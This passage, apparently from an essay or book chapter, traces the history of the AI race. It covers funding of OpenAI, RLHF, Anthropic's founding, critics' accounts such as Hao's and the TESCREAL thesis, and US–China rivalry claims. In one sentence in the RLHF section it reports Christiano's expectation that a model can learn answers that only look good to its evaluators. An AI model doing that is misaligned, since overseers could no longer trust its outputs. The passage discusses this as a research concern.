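The money is easier to trace at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy is a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, one of the five people Altman had wanted to govern the lab's technology. The foundation explained its grant in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research. The foundation offered $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on anything, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. He planned to visit about once a week and to oversee safety and governance with one other director.

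Open Philanthropy said it made the grant more for this partnership than for the work the money would fund. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. It also disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. There is little reason to doubt this account, because the funder wrote it at the time and included details that were awkward for itself.

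People disagreed from the start about what OpenAI gained from the grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money meant little to OpenAI, which instead gained approval from people concerned about safety. He may have underestimated how much the money mattered, because OpenAI had received far less than the $1 billion it announced. Its 2017 tax filing shows that it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its costs, so $10 million from the grant would have covered nearly a third of that year's spending.

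OpenAI was already fifteen months old when it received the grant, so the grant did not create it. A contributor to *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalls that Altman was relaxed about the grant and would have been happy to go without it. Karnofsky has since said that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. The foundation helped fund a lab that was advancing AI, and accepted this in return for influence.

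### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

At OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements to give AI a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. A programmer can tell a program to maximise its score in a video game, but there is no score for being helpful. For a language model, RLHF usually has four steps.

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
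2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. A second network, called the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The language model writes more answers, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, the reward model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

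P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of answers A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.73. If the person does choose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the scores more. The fourth step also penalises the model for straying from the answers it would have given before. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange text that scores well but people would dislike.

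Christiano, Legg, Amodei and colleagues first tested the idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without having to define one, using about 900 human comparisons of pairs of short video clips.

Christiano regarded this as safety research because he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI with people's wishes was to have people evaluate its actions. Most researchers he spoke to thought this would need too much human labour. He expected the simple version to fail eventually, since a model can learn to give answers that only look good to the people evaluating them. He wanted to get it working so that he could move on to better versions, in which AI helps people evaluate.

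The project also gave safety researchers a reason to want stronger language models. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model capable of "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao describes how Amodei worked with Radford to build GPT-2, partly for this purpose.

### Did RLHF make ChatGPT possible?

In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to answers from GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT. Critics in the safety community concluded that RLHF had made language models profitable and so brought dangerous AI closer.

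Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, replied that imitating good examples works nearly as well as RLHF and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it was worth money. He argued that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models were and led to more sudden progress later. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

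Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered in the comments that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put the gap between their releases at one and a half years, but it was two and a half. Anthropic, some of whose staff had come from OpenAI, was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, ran on a much better underlying model than GPT-3, and came out after two years of progress that the public had not noticed.

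Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that. He guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly into AGI and worried about more companies joining the race. Both guesses are about ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF can account for only part of its effect.

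The evidence about RLHF alone was messy. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 on answers that people rated highly and a later one with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement, but other commenters pointed out that the two versions might also differ in their training data. Habryka cited Microsoft's new Bing, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023, as a chatbot without RLHF. He was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter noted that Google's LaMDA, which was trained without RLHF, had behaved better than Bing.

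In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, which complicates Habryka's claim about other labs. But Sparrow does not show that a lab without these people would have done the same, because Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior researchers, had led OpenAI's first RLHF work on language models.

A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does more to prevent bad ones. If so, the critics have a stronger case than the modest test results imply. Google had kept its chatbots private partly because they might say something foolish or offensive. RLHF reduced that risk, so it probably made a public chatbot possible sooner, though ChatGPT also depended on GPT-3.5 and a free chat window.

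Christiano himself thought critics had a stronger case against safety-minded people helping to train language models at all than against RLHF. Anthropic's founders had been among the most important of those people.

### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Hao, he argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have a lead it could use to work on safety. He wanted to use all 10,000 GPUs in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. OpenAI then began selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of publishing the GPT-3 paper.

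Hao reports that Amodei and others complained to individual board members about Altman. They believed he had already decided on the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 while letting dissenters think they had a say. She adds that Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. By her account, the group hurried to leave and start a safety lab because the scaling laws implied that each new frontier model would cost more than the last, so competing would become more expensive the longer they waited. "We're on a clock", one of them told her.

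Amodei gave a different account in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He denied that the group left because of the Microsoft deal or because it opposed selling AI, and pointed out that he had worked on GPT-3's commercial release. He said they had their own vision of how to build AI safely and that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive. Someone who has worked at Anthropic since 2021 has also called Hao an unreliable source on the company. In both accounts the founders lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, and in neither do they object to large models.

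People worried about AI risk provided much of Anthropic's early funding. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried gave heavily to AI safety, bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, also served on Anthropic's board. Karnofsky joined the company in 2025, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character.

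### A safety lab at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's reasons for building the kind of system it fears. The most serious problems may appear only in models near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety changes as models grow. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of the danger.

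A lab that must study the most capable models needs a new one whenever a competitor builds something better, and its own models give competitors a reason to do so. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off and said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research and did not release Claude until March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

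Anthropic gave up the chance to launch before ChatGPT by holding Claude back, so its restraint was real, but it may not have slowed anyone else. If the rumour reported by Business Insider is right, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because it had heard about Anthropic's chatbot. The eventual release of Claude also puzzled some supporters. Under the copy of the essay *Anthropic* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked what releasing Claude would do except intensify the race. Another noted that a limited release had come about two months after FTX, Anthropic's biggest funder, went bankrupt and a month before Google invested $300 million. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic needed money.

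Many supporters believed that Anthropic had promised to stay slightly behind. A commenter discussing *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalls an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front but not at it, to avoid accelerating the race. Moskovitz reportedly got a similar impression from talks with Amodei. The published essay contains no such promise. Some employees have reportedly said staying behind was a priority for a time but never a commitment.

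Anthropic's plans soon contradicted whatever Amodei said in private. In April 2023, a month after the essay on safety, TechCrunch obtained a pitch to investors in which Anthropic proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. Anthropic also wrote that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for others to catch up, which is an argument for racing.

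Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised it as better than its competitors on standard tests. In the discussion of *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, one commenter called a small lead over the year-old GPT-4 "hardly a major accelerant". Another replied that perceptions can matter more than the size of a lead. Later Claude models have repeatedly advanced the frontier, and Anthropic has revised some of its safety commitments. Its defenders say a lab needs successful products before competitors or governments will copy its safety practices.

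### From warnings to faster progress

These links support an argument with three premises: the warnings drew in founders and funders, the labs those people built were decisive, and AI would have advanced more slowly without them.

The warnings drew people into AGI work, though they affected each lab differently. DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI anyway and got an introduction. OpenAI's founders had read the warnings and also feared Google. Anthropic depended on the warnings most, since concern about safety gave it its stated purpose and attracted its first investors and many of its recruits. The founders of each new lab also distrusted an existing one. These people were cautious because they thought AGI could end or remake the world, and the same belief gave them a strong reason to care who built it, so they were unwilling to leave the work to a rival.

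It is harder to show that their labs were decisive. Google researchers with no particular interest in AI risk invented the transformer, and Radford's first GPT did not come out of safety research either. But Amodei pushed to make GPT-3 so large, and several of Anthropic's founders helped write the 2020 scaling-law paper. Google could have built a model like GPT-3 first but did not. The best evidence for the account is therefore these people's work as engineers and managers, not their warnings.

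Tallinn disputes the last premise, at least for his own money. He says Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the same sum from ordinary investors, he spends his returns on AI safety, and declining would not obviously have made the world better. His claim about other investors is plausible for Anthropic in 2021 but less so for DeepMind in 2010, when few investors were like Thiel. Tallinn admits that his investment may have signalled approval, which could have helped Anthropic recruit.

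Others accept that progress was faster but deny that this was bad. Christiano and others at OpenAI worried about a "hardware overhang". If labs hold back while chips keep improving, someone can later use all that hardware at once, and AI may leap ahead before anyone has studied the stages in between. Critics reply that this argument depends on a fixed supply of hardware, but racing now increases that supply because labs' spending pays for more and better chips. Another defence is that if everyone worried about AI refuses to build it, the labs will still exist but employ only people who are not worried. The strength of this defence depends on how much worried staff can change from inside a lab and how much they speed it up by joining.

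Yudkowsky accepts much of this history but draws a different lesson from it. He founded an institute in 2000 to speed up AI, then changed his mind when he came to think that a superintelligence would not be good by default. On *Bankless* he called the founding of OpenAI "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". In his view, its founders worried about the wrong people getting AI when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely. He has also blamed Musk for destroying a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among researchers.

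## The critics' account: power and ideology behind the missions

Critics of the industry think the labs' missions were useful to the people who announced them, whether or not those people were sincere. A promise to protect humanity attracted researchers who had other offers and gave investors a reason to overlook losses. It also made a few companies' control of a powerful technology look responsible. The critics add that the labs chose to build ever larger models when they didn't have to, and that this choice favoured whoever could pay for them.

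In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that a company that warns of extinction also makes itself look indispensable. O'Sullivan describes executives who pose as "humanity's reluctant guardians" while asking for capital and light regulation. They then justify hurrying by pointing to the threat of a less careful competitor. Constant forecasts also make AGI seem inevitable. Investors fund it because it seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments avoid burdening their own leading companies. This could contribute to a race even if every executive were sincere.

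O'Sullivan goes further and says it is really all about profit. His main example is November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them and Altman, and he returned. The episode shows that a non-profit board could not overrule its staff and its main funder together, but it doesn't establish why the staff sided with Altman.

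O'Sullivan also dismisses Anthropic's caution as "elaborate safety theatre", but Anthropic's refusal of a Pentagon demand is evidence against that. Fletcher and Khan report that in February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military use of Claude and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would end its federal contracts. They leave open whether Anthropic refused from conviction, for publicity or to get a better deal, and note that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store at the same time.

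### Companies as empires

Karen Hao gives the most detailed version of this account in *Empire of AI*. She conducted about 300 interviews with some 260 people, including about 90 current and former OpenAI staff, as Hendrix (2025) notes in *Decolonizing the Future*. She also used correspondence and documents, but Altman would not speak to her.

Hao compared the labs with colonial empires in four ways in an interview with The Intercept (2026), a news site that is suing OpenAI over its training data. Empires took resources that were not theirs, as labs take people's writing and photographs to train models. They grew rich on badly paid or unpaid labour. They controlled what people could know, and Hao thinks labs do the same because they employ or fund most AI researchers. Lastly, each empire claimed a civilising mission and pointed to a worse empire it had to beat. For OpenAI the worse empire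 was Google, and Silicon Valley now mostly names China.

Only the last of the four comparisons explains why the labs would race. Hao used to describe the whole AI industry as one empire but now describes each company as a separate empire, because the British, French and Dutch each justified their conquests by claiming to be better than the others. A company that fears a bad rival has a reason to expand, and its expansion gives the rival the same reason. OpenAI's founders wrote something similar about DeepMind. The other three comparisons describe how labs gathered data, workers and influence, which a company could do without a competitor.

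Hao also attributes the race to OpenAI. She told Hendrix that DeepMind cited AGI as its purpose but did not treat it as a race or as something that needed enormous scale. In her account, OpenAI presented itself as the anti-DeepMind, then enlarged its models, data and computers to stay in front, and the rest of the industry followed.

Some evidence weakens this claim. Other companies were already competing or scaling up on their own. Google outbid Baidu for Hinton's team in 2012, and its BERT model helped set off the rush to larger language models. OpenAI also appears not to have begun with a plan to scale. Sutskever made the case for huge clusters only in June 2017, about eighteen months after the rivalry with DeepMind began, so the plan to win that rivalry with hardware came later. Hao's description fits OpenAI from 2017 onwards better than it fits the lab's founding.

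She has corrected one serious error. Her book said that a data centre Google planned in Chile could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the local population. That figure was wrong because a government document had given the town's water use in the wrong unit. The corrected text says only that the data centre could use more water than the town. The error affects her environmental argument but not her account of OpenAI's decisions, which relies on different sources.

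### Was scaling a choice?

Hao told Drilled that scaling models at all costs is "also an ideology" and that there is "no scientific basis" for choosing it. She prefers specialised AI. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she cites DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind trained it on a relatively modest number of chips, and its developers won a Nobel Prize for it.

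Hao is wrong that scaling had "no scientific basis". Kaplan and colleagues had measured how much models gained from being larger, and further scaling has led to models that have produced groundbreaking mathematics. AlphaFold is also a poor substitute for a general language model, because it was designed for a single problem and can't write a letter or a program. Hao's better argument is that a lab can use a scaling law to predict what a bigger model will probably achieve, but not to determine whether anyone should want it.

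The history partly supports her. OpenAI did choose to scale, since Google could have built a model like GPT-3 first and did not. Competition then left other companies with much less choice. After ChatGPT, Google would have put its search business at risk by staying out.

Fletcher and Khan look for such decisions systematically, using a method they call critical pathway analysis. They start from today's dominant products and work backwards, asking what made each step possible. They rely on company announcements, court filings, technical papers and journalism, and they label their more speculative explanations as hypotheses. They claim that a few decisions had large effects and closed off other routes.

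Fletcher and Khan think OpenAI's most consequential commercial decision was to sell access to GPT-3 through an API. Releasing the parameters would have let other researchers build on the model, but OpenAI kept them private, which made the model an asset to protect. Fletcher and Khan see the later open models, including Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral, as responses to that decision. They also regret that OpenAI did not make the cautious, staged release of GPT-2 its normal practice. In 2023, OpenAI promised four years of work by a team studying how to control highly capable AI, but it dissolved the team within a year.

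Some of these abandoned alternatives could still have led to a race. Fletcher and Khan themselves think that releasing GPT-3 would have sped up experimentation. It would also have helped more companies compete, which is what Alexander warned about in 2015. They also suggest that ChatGPT may have slowed progress towards AGI, because a product with 100 million users brings lawsuits, regulators and overheads. That is hard to believe, given how much investment and competition followed its release.

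Comparing labs that made different choices is a good test of their argument. Anthropic's founders made safety its purpose from the start and set it up as a public benefit corporation. Even so, Amazon committed up to $4 billion to it in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024, in an arrangement much like OpenAI's with Microsoft. Fletcher and Khan concede that the alternative was to fall behind. If two labs with different structures both ended up depending on a cloud company, the cost of competing probably mattered more than either lab's early decisions. They could answer that Anthropic is not an independent case because the same small group of people moves between the labs and takes its habits along, though they offer that explanation as a hypothesis.

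### Ideals absorbed by large companies

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, emphasizes money more than anyone's decisions. In *Supremacy* (2024) she follows Altman and Hassabis side by side. Both men set out to build AGI for the public good, found that it needed more computing than they could pay for, and turned to a technology giant. She draws on reporting about the two labs, including DeepMind's long and unsuccessful attempt to win more independence from Google. She concludes that the giants' commercial interests gradually replaced the founders' aims and turned two research projects into rival products.

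Olson's argument fits DeepMind better than OpenAI, which wanted to beat DeepMind before making any agreement with Microsoft. The argument would also be weaker if the founders had wanted to control AGI themselves from the beginning, because the companies would then have had less idealism to absorb.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Most accounts of the race take it for granted that people wanted AGI. Timnit Gebru, the researcher who left Google in the dispute over her paper on language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why. Their answer, in a 2024 paper, is a family of beliefs that they call TESCREAL. Each letter stands for a movement or an idea:

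- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, which flourished around 1990.
- Singularitarianism expects technology, perhaps driven by self-improving AI, to change the world faster than people can comprehend.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, expects people to merge with machines and spread through space.
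- Rationalism is the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason.
- Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good.
- Longtermism holds that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and ties between organisations, and histories of eugenics in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They found that the movements share members, wealthy funders and a belief that AGI will bring either paradise or extinction. They also trace transhumanism back to twentieth-century eugenicists such as Julian Huxley, and say the movements still show the same contempt for supposedly less intelligent people. The charge is serious, but an idea's origins don't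 show why a particular founder started a lab.

The causal claim varies in strength. Torres writes in *TESCREAL* that the AGI race "emerged out of" this movement. Torres's earlier Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, calls the beliefs "a central reason" companies are trying to build AGI. The essay accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits but says this is "only part of the picture".

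The thesis fits DeepMind best. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term AGI with a 2007 book, credits Legg with suggesting the term and also wrote a manifesto for Cosmism. Legg and Hassabis then found their first large investor through Yudkowsky. These beliefs can explain what the commercial account can't, which is why anyone pursued AGI in 2010, when there was no market for it. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalls that people with such ideas were once a fringe she could avoid. She thinks they now lead the field's funding, and mentions the hundreds of millions of dollars that effective altruists gave Anthropic.

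The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Torres quotes Musk calling longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", but Musk wrote that in 2022, seven years after he helped found the lab. Torres also notes that Altman put $180 million into a company that aims to lengthen human life and signed up with another that preserves brains. These are transhumanist interests, but Altman gave Google as his reason when he proposed the lab to Musk.

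Another difficulty is that Torres counts anyone with links to more than one of the seven as a "TESCREAList." That includes Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls developing AI a moral obligation. The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agrees that the two men share assumptions, for instance that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but both believe in elections. Shared assumptions explain why people are having the argument, but some other motive or belief must explain why one person builds a lab and another wants it closed.

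Brennan also objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records the same complaint from other researchers, some of them outside the AI safety community. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) makes a case similar to Torres's against the industry's techno-utopian beliefs, but lists fewer of them (transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism) and acknowledges that effective altruism is not monolithic.

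Companies with few believers in these ideologies also joined the race, which suggests that ideology was not needed to drive it. Microsoft invested in OpenAI out of concern about Google, and Meta built a model the size of GPT-3 although its best-known AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was sceptical about AGI. Gebru and Torres reply that the ideologies drive the race even though not everyone in it subscribes to them. This is reasonable if believers started the work and others joined for money. In that case, though, the thesis explains where the goal of AGI came from but not much about why the competition grew so large.

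### Friendlier books and their sources

Three other books are more sympathetic to the people they describe. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), published before ChatGPT put OpenAI in the lead, is about a small group of researchers and the companies that bid for them. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), presents him as a dealmaker who sincerely believes in technological progress. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* portrays Hassabis as a scientist who wanted a single careful project and ended up in a race.

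These writers had different access to their subjects. Shortly before Hagey's and Hao's books appeared in May 2025, Altman posted that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books, one of which was Hagey's. Hao told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to hers. Mallaby drew on his long conversations with Hassabis and on interviews with Hassabis's rivals and estranged co-founder, as Software Engineering Daily notes. Despite their different access, both Hagey and Hao report that Altman's own senior colleagues complained to the board about his honesty.

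Its effect is easier to see in the sale of DeepMind. Mallaby explains the sale by Hassabis's reasons for it, mainly the need for money and computing power, while Olson treats it as the start of a long loss of control. They don't conflict on the main facts. But Mallaby's interviews began around the time of ChatGPT's release, when Hassabis had worked for Google for almost nine years and had good reason to remember the sale as a sound decision. Olson had reported on the failed negotiations for independence, so she knew more about what the founders did not get.

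Accounts of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI also differ. Fletcher and Khan worked from published statements, which emphasised safety, and conclude that OpenAI lost the strongest group arguing for safety as part of a system's design. Hao interviewed people who had been there, and in her account Amodei wanted more control and wanted to scale up faster than some of his colleagues did. The published statements came from people launching a company with safety as its selling point, while anyone who had stayed at OpenAI had a reason to describe those who left as ambitious. Hao's account is more detailed and, unlike the safety account, explains why the new lab immediately began building large models.

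### Sincere belief and the wish for control

The founders' private emails from 2015 to 2018 are the best evidence against the claim that the missions were a cover, because the founders described the dangers of AI to one another in much the same language they used in public.

The emails are better evidence of sincerity for some founders than for others. Hao told Hendrix that Altman wins people over by describing a future they want to be part of. When Altman wrote to Musk about Google in May 2015, he was addressing a rich man who already feared Google, so the email is better evidence of Musk's beliefs than of Altman's. Hao herself told Scientific American that it is "really hard to figure out" whether Altman believes the grand claims about AGI or finds them politically useful. Even a friendly interviewer, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, told him that behind the stated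 motives he saw "an incredibly ambitious young man". The 2017 warning to Musk about an "AGI dictatorship" is stronger evidence of sincerity, because its writers risked angering their most prominent donor.

The same emails support the critics on recruitment, which was Sutskever's stated reason for sharing research in the early years.

The critics' account can be true even if the founders were sincere. Someone who believes that AGI could give one person power over everyone else has a strong reason to keep it away from other people, and the surest way to do that is to control it. Altman's plan of June 2015, which left the hardest decisions to five wealthy men, already combined the wish to keep AGI out of others' hands with the wish to control it.

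## The national account: competition between the United States and China

The national account explains the race by starting with governments, while critics of the labs and the labs' own founders both explain it by what people inside the companies wanted. According to this account, the United States and China each came to see AI as a source of military and economic power, and neither could let the other lead. American labs hurried, on this view, because their country was competing and Chinese labs would have gone ahead if they had slowed down.

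### The case for national rivalry

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's "primary" leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the plan's call to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition and to protect national security. The State Council also admitted that China lagged partly because it lacked high-end chips, and the industry ministry made chips for training neural networks a priority.

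Other governments soon talked about AI the same way. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By April 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced AI initiatives, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS.

The fullest version of the argument concerns AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, find that the argument rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gains that advantage, and that some other country is racing or probably will. A government that accepts all four has a strong reason to hurry and to slow its rival down.

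Defenders support the second assumption by arguing that a small lead would grow, because once AI can do most AI research, the country with the better system improves it faster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The leader might build missile defences or cyberweapons that neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent.

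The national account can be true even if governments did not found the labs. Rivalry could explain why nobody stopped them, since a government that fears a foreign competitor has a reason to leave its own companies alone.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote about China

On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded a New York Times article about the Chinese plan to Brockman and Sutskever. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman replied that he agreed completely and set out three stages for OpenAI. It would remain a research non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company doing research and hardware in 2018, and then become a government project at a date he marked only with question marks.

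This exchange, which OpenAI published in 2024, is the best early evidence for the national account, but it is weak. The founders were already discussing a change of course. Eight days earlier, Brockman had told Shivon Zilis, the go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. The day before that, Sutskever had asked for thousands more GPUs in a memo that compared OpenAI with Google, DeepMind and Facebook. The published part of the memo doesn't mention China. Musk also seems to have worried more about theft than about losing the race, and better security would address theft more directly than faster research would.

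In the emails OpenAI released with this exchange, the founders discuss Google or DeepMind as a competitor on six dates between February 2016 and December 2018, and China on one. In January 2018, six months after reading about the Chinese plan, Musk warned that without drastic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance", which presumably included China. Brockman answered that OpenAI should convey a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that it would not risk destroying the world to win a close race. He borrowed the phrase from a Cold War slogan for people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war, which suggests that China was not his main worry.

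OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and some passages remain redacted. But it had no obvious reason to hide early worries about China, because it argues in the same post that the United States must remain "the global leader in AI".

In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it. Brockman's third stage suggests that the founders were seriously considering a government project, so Altman may have been sincere about wanting one. Even so, the founders wrote to one another mostly about Google rather than China.

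### A race and talk of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They wrote the paper in November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan. They thought talk of a race partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its ambitions. They warned that competitors might cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict could become more likely.

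A race is dangerous because each side skips precautions to save time, and talk of a race can create the same dangers before one has begun. A government that believes it is behind may relax its rules or restrict its rival's trade, which gives the rival a real reason to respond. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encouraged collaboration.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at Cambridge, went further in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, arguing that the US–China race to AGI began as a fiction and that the real race is among American companies. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he calls it plausible that AI will someday let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he disputes the fourth assumption, that China is racing for that advantage.

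He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not achieve it. They said China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Manhattan Project-style investment. Official policy focused on getting businesses to use AI, to move the economy away from cheap exports. Transformer adds that the government's main AI strategy, AI+, never mentions AGI, and that Beijing has not centralized control of the country's computing power, as a state AGI project would require.

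Most of the evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. China's five-year plan of March 2026 also mentions exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese term can equally mean general-purpose AI. A secret programme is also possible, but its data centres would be hard to hide.

### How companies used China in Washington

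*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines where the talk of competition with China came from. It traces how technology companies and investors invoked China, and which policies they were seeking when they did. Lu's article in *Transformer*, which draws on the study, follows the argument from 2017 through congressional hearings, newspaper advertisements, essays and submissions to government, and compares it with contracts, donations and official appointments.

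| Who | What they said | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Restricting work such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead | Lighter regulation after a privacy scandal |
| A federal commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, 2021 | China's progress "should concern all Americans" | More military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
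| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | A California bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of a bill requiring safety tests |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, 2025 | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan from the new president |
| OpenAI, 2025 | China, named more than 30 times in one submission | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
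| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China "could surpass us economically and militarily" | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia, which designs most AI chips | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Looser controls on chip exports |

Anthropic and Nvidia both accept that the United States is in a race with China, but they ask for opposite policies. A government therefore can't settle its policy from the idea of a race alone, and companies can use that idea to support almost any request. Nvidia's position suits its interest in selling chips abroad. Anthropic's position would hold back its Chinese competitors, although Amodei has also long argued that democracies should reach powerful AI first.

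Some of the people who promoted this account made money. Palantir, a data company, won military contracts worth up to $10 billion while its chief executive was warning about China, and Scale AI won a $249 million military contract in 2022. After publishing his 2024 essay on the race, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, finds that companies and security officials also cite competition with China to argue against antitrust and privacy rules.

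This method shows who benefited from the argument more clearly than whose mind it changed, because officials may already have believed in the contest. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a speaker agrees that people on both sides see a race but denies that the race motivates most American policy. The argument has also failed at least once. In 2025 its supporters warned that America would lose to China unless Congress barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but Congress did not enact the ban.

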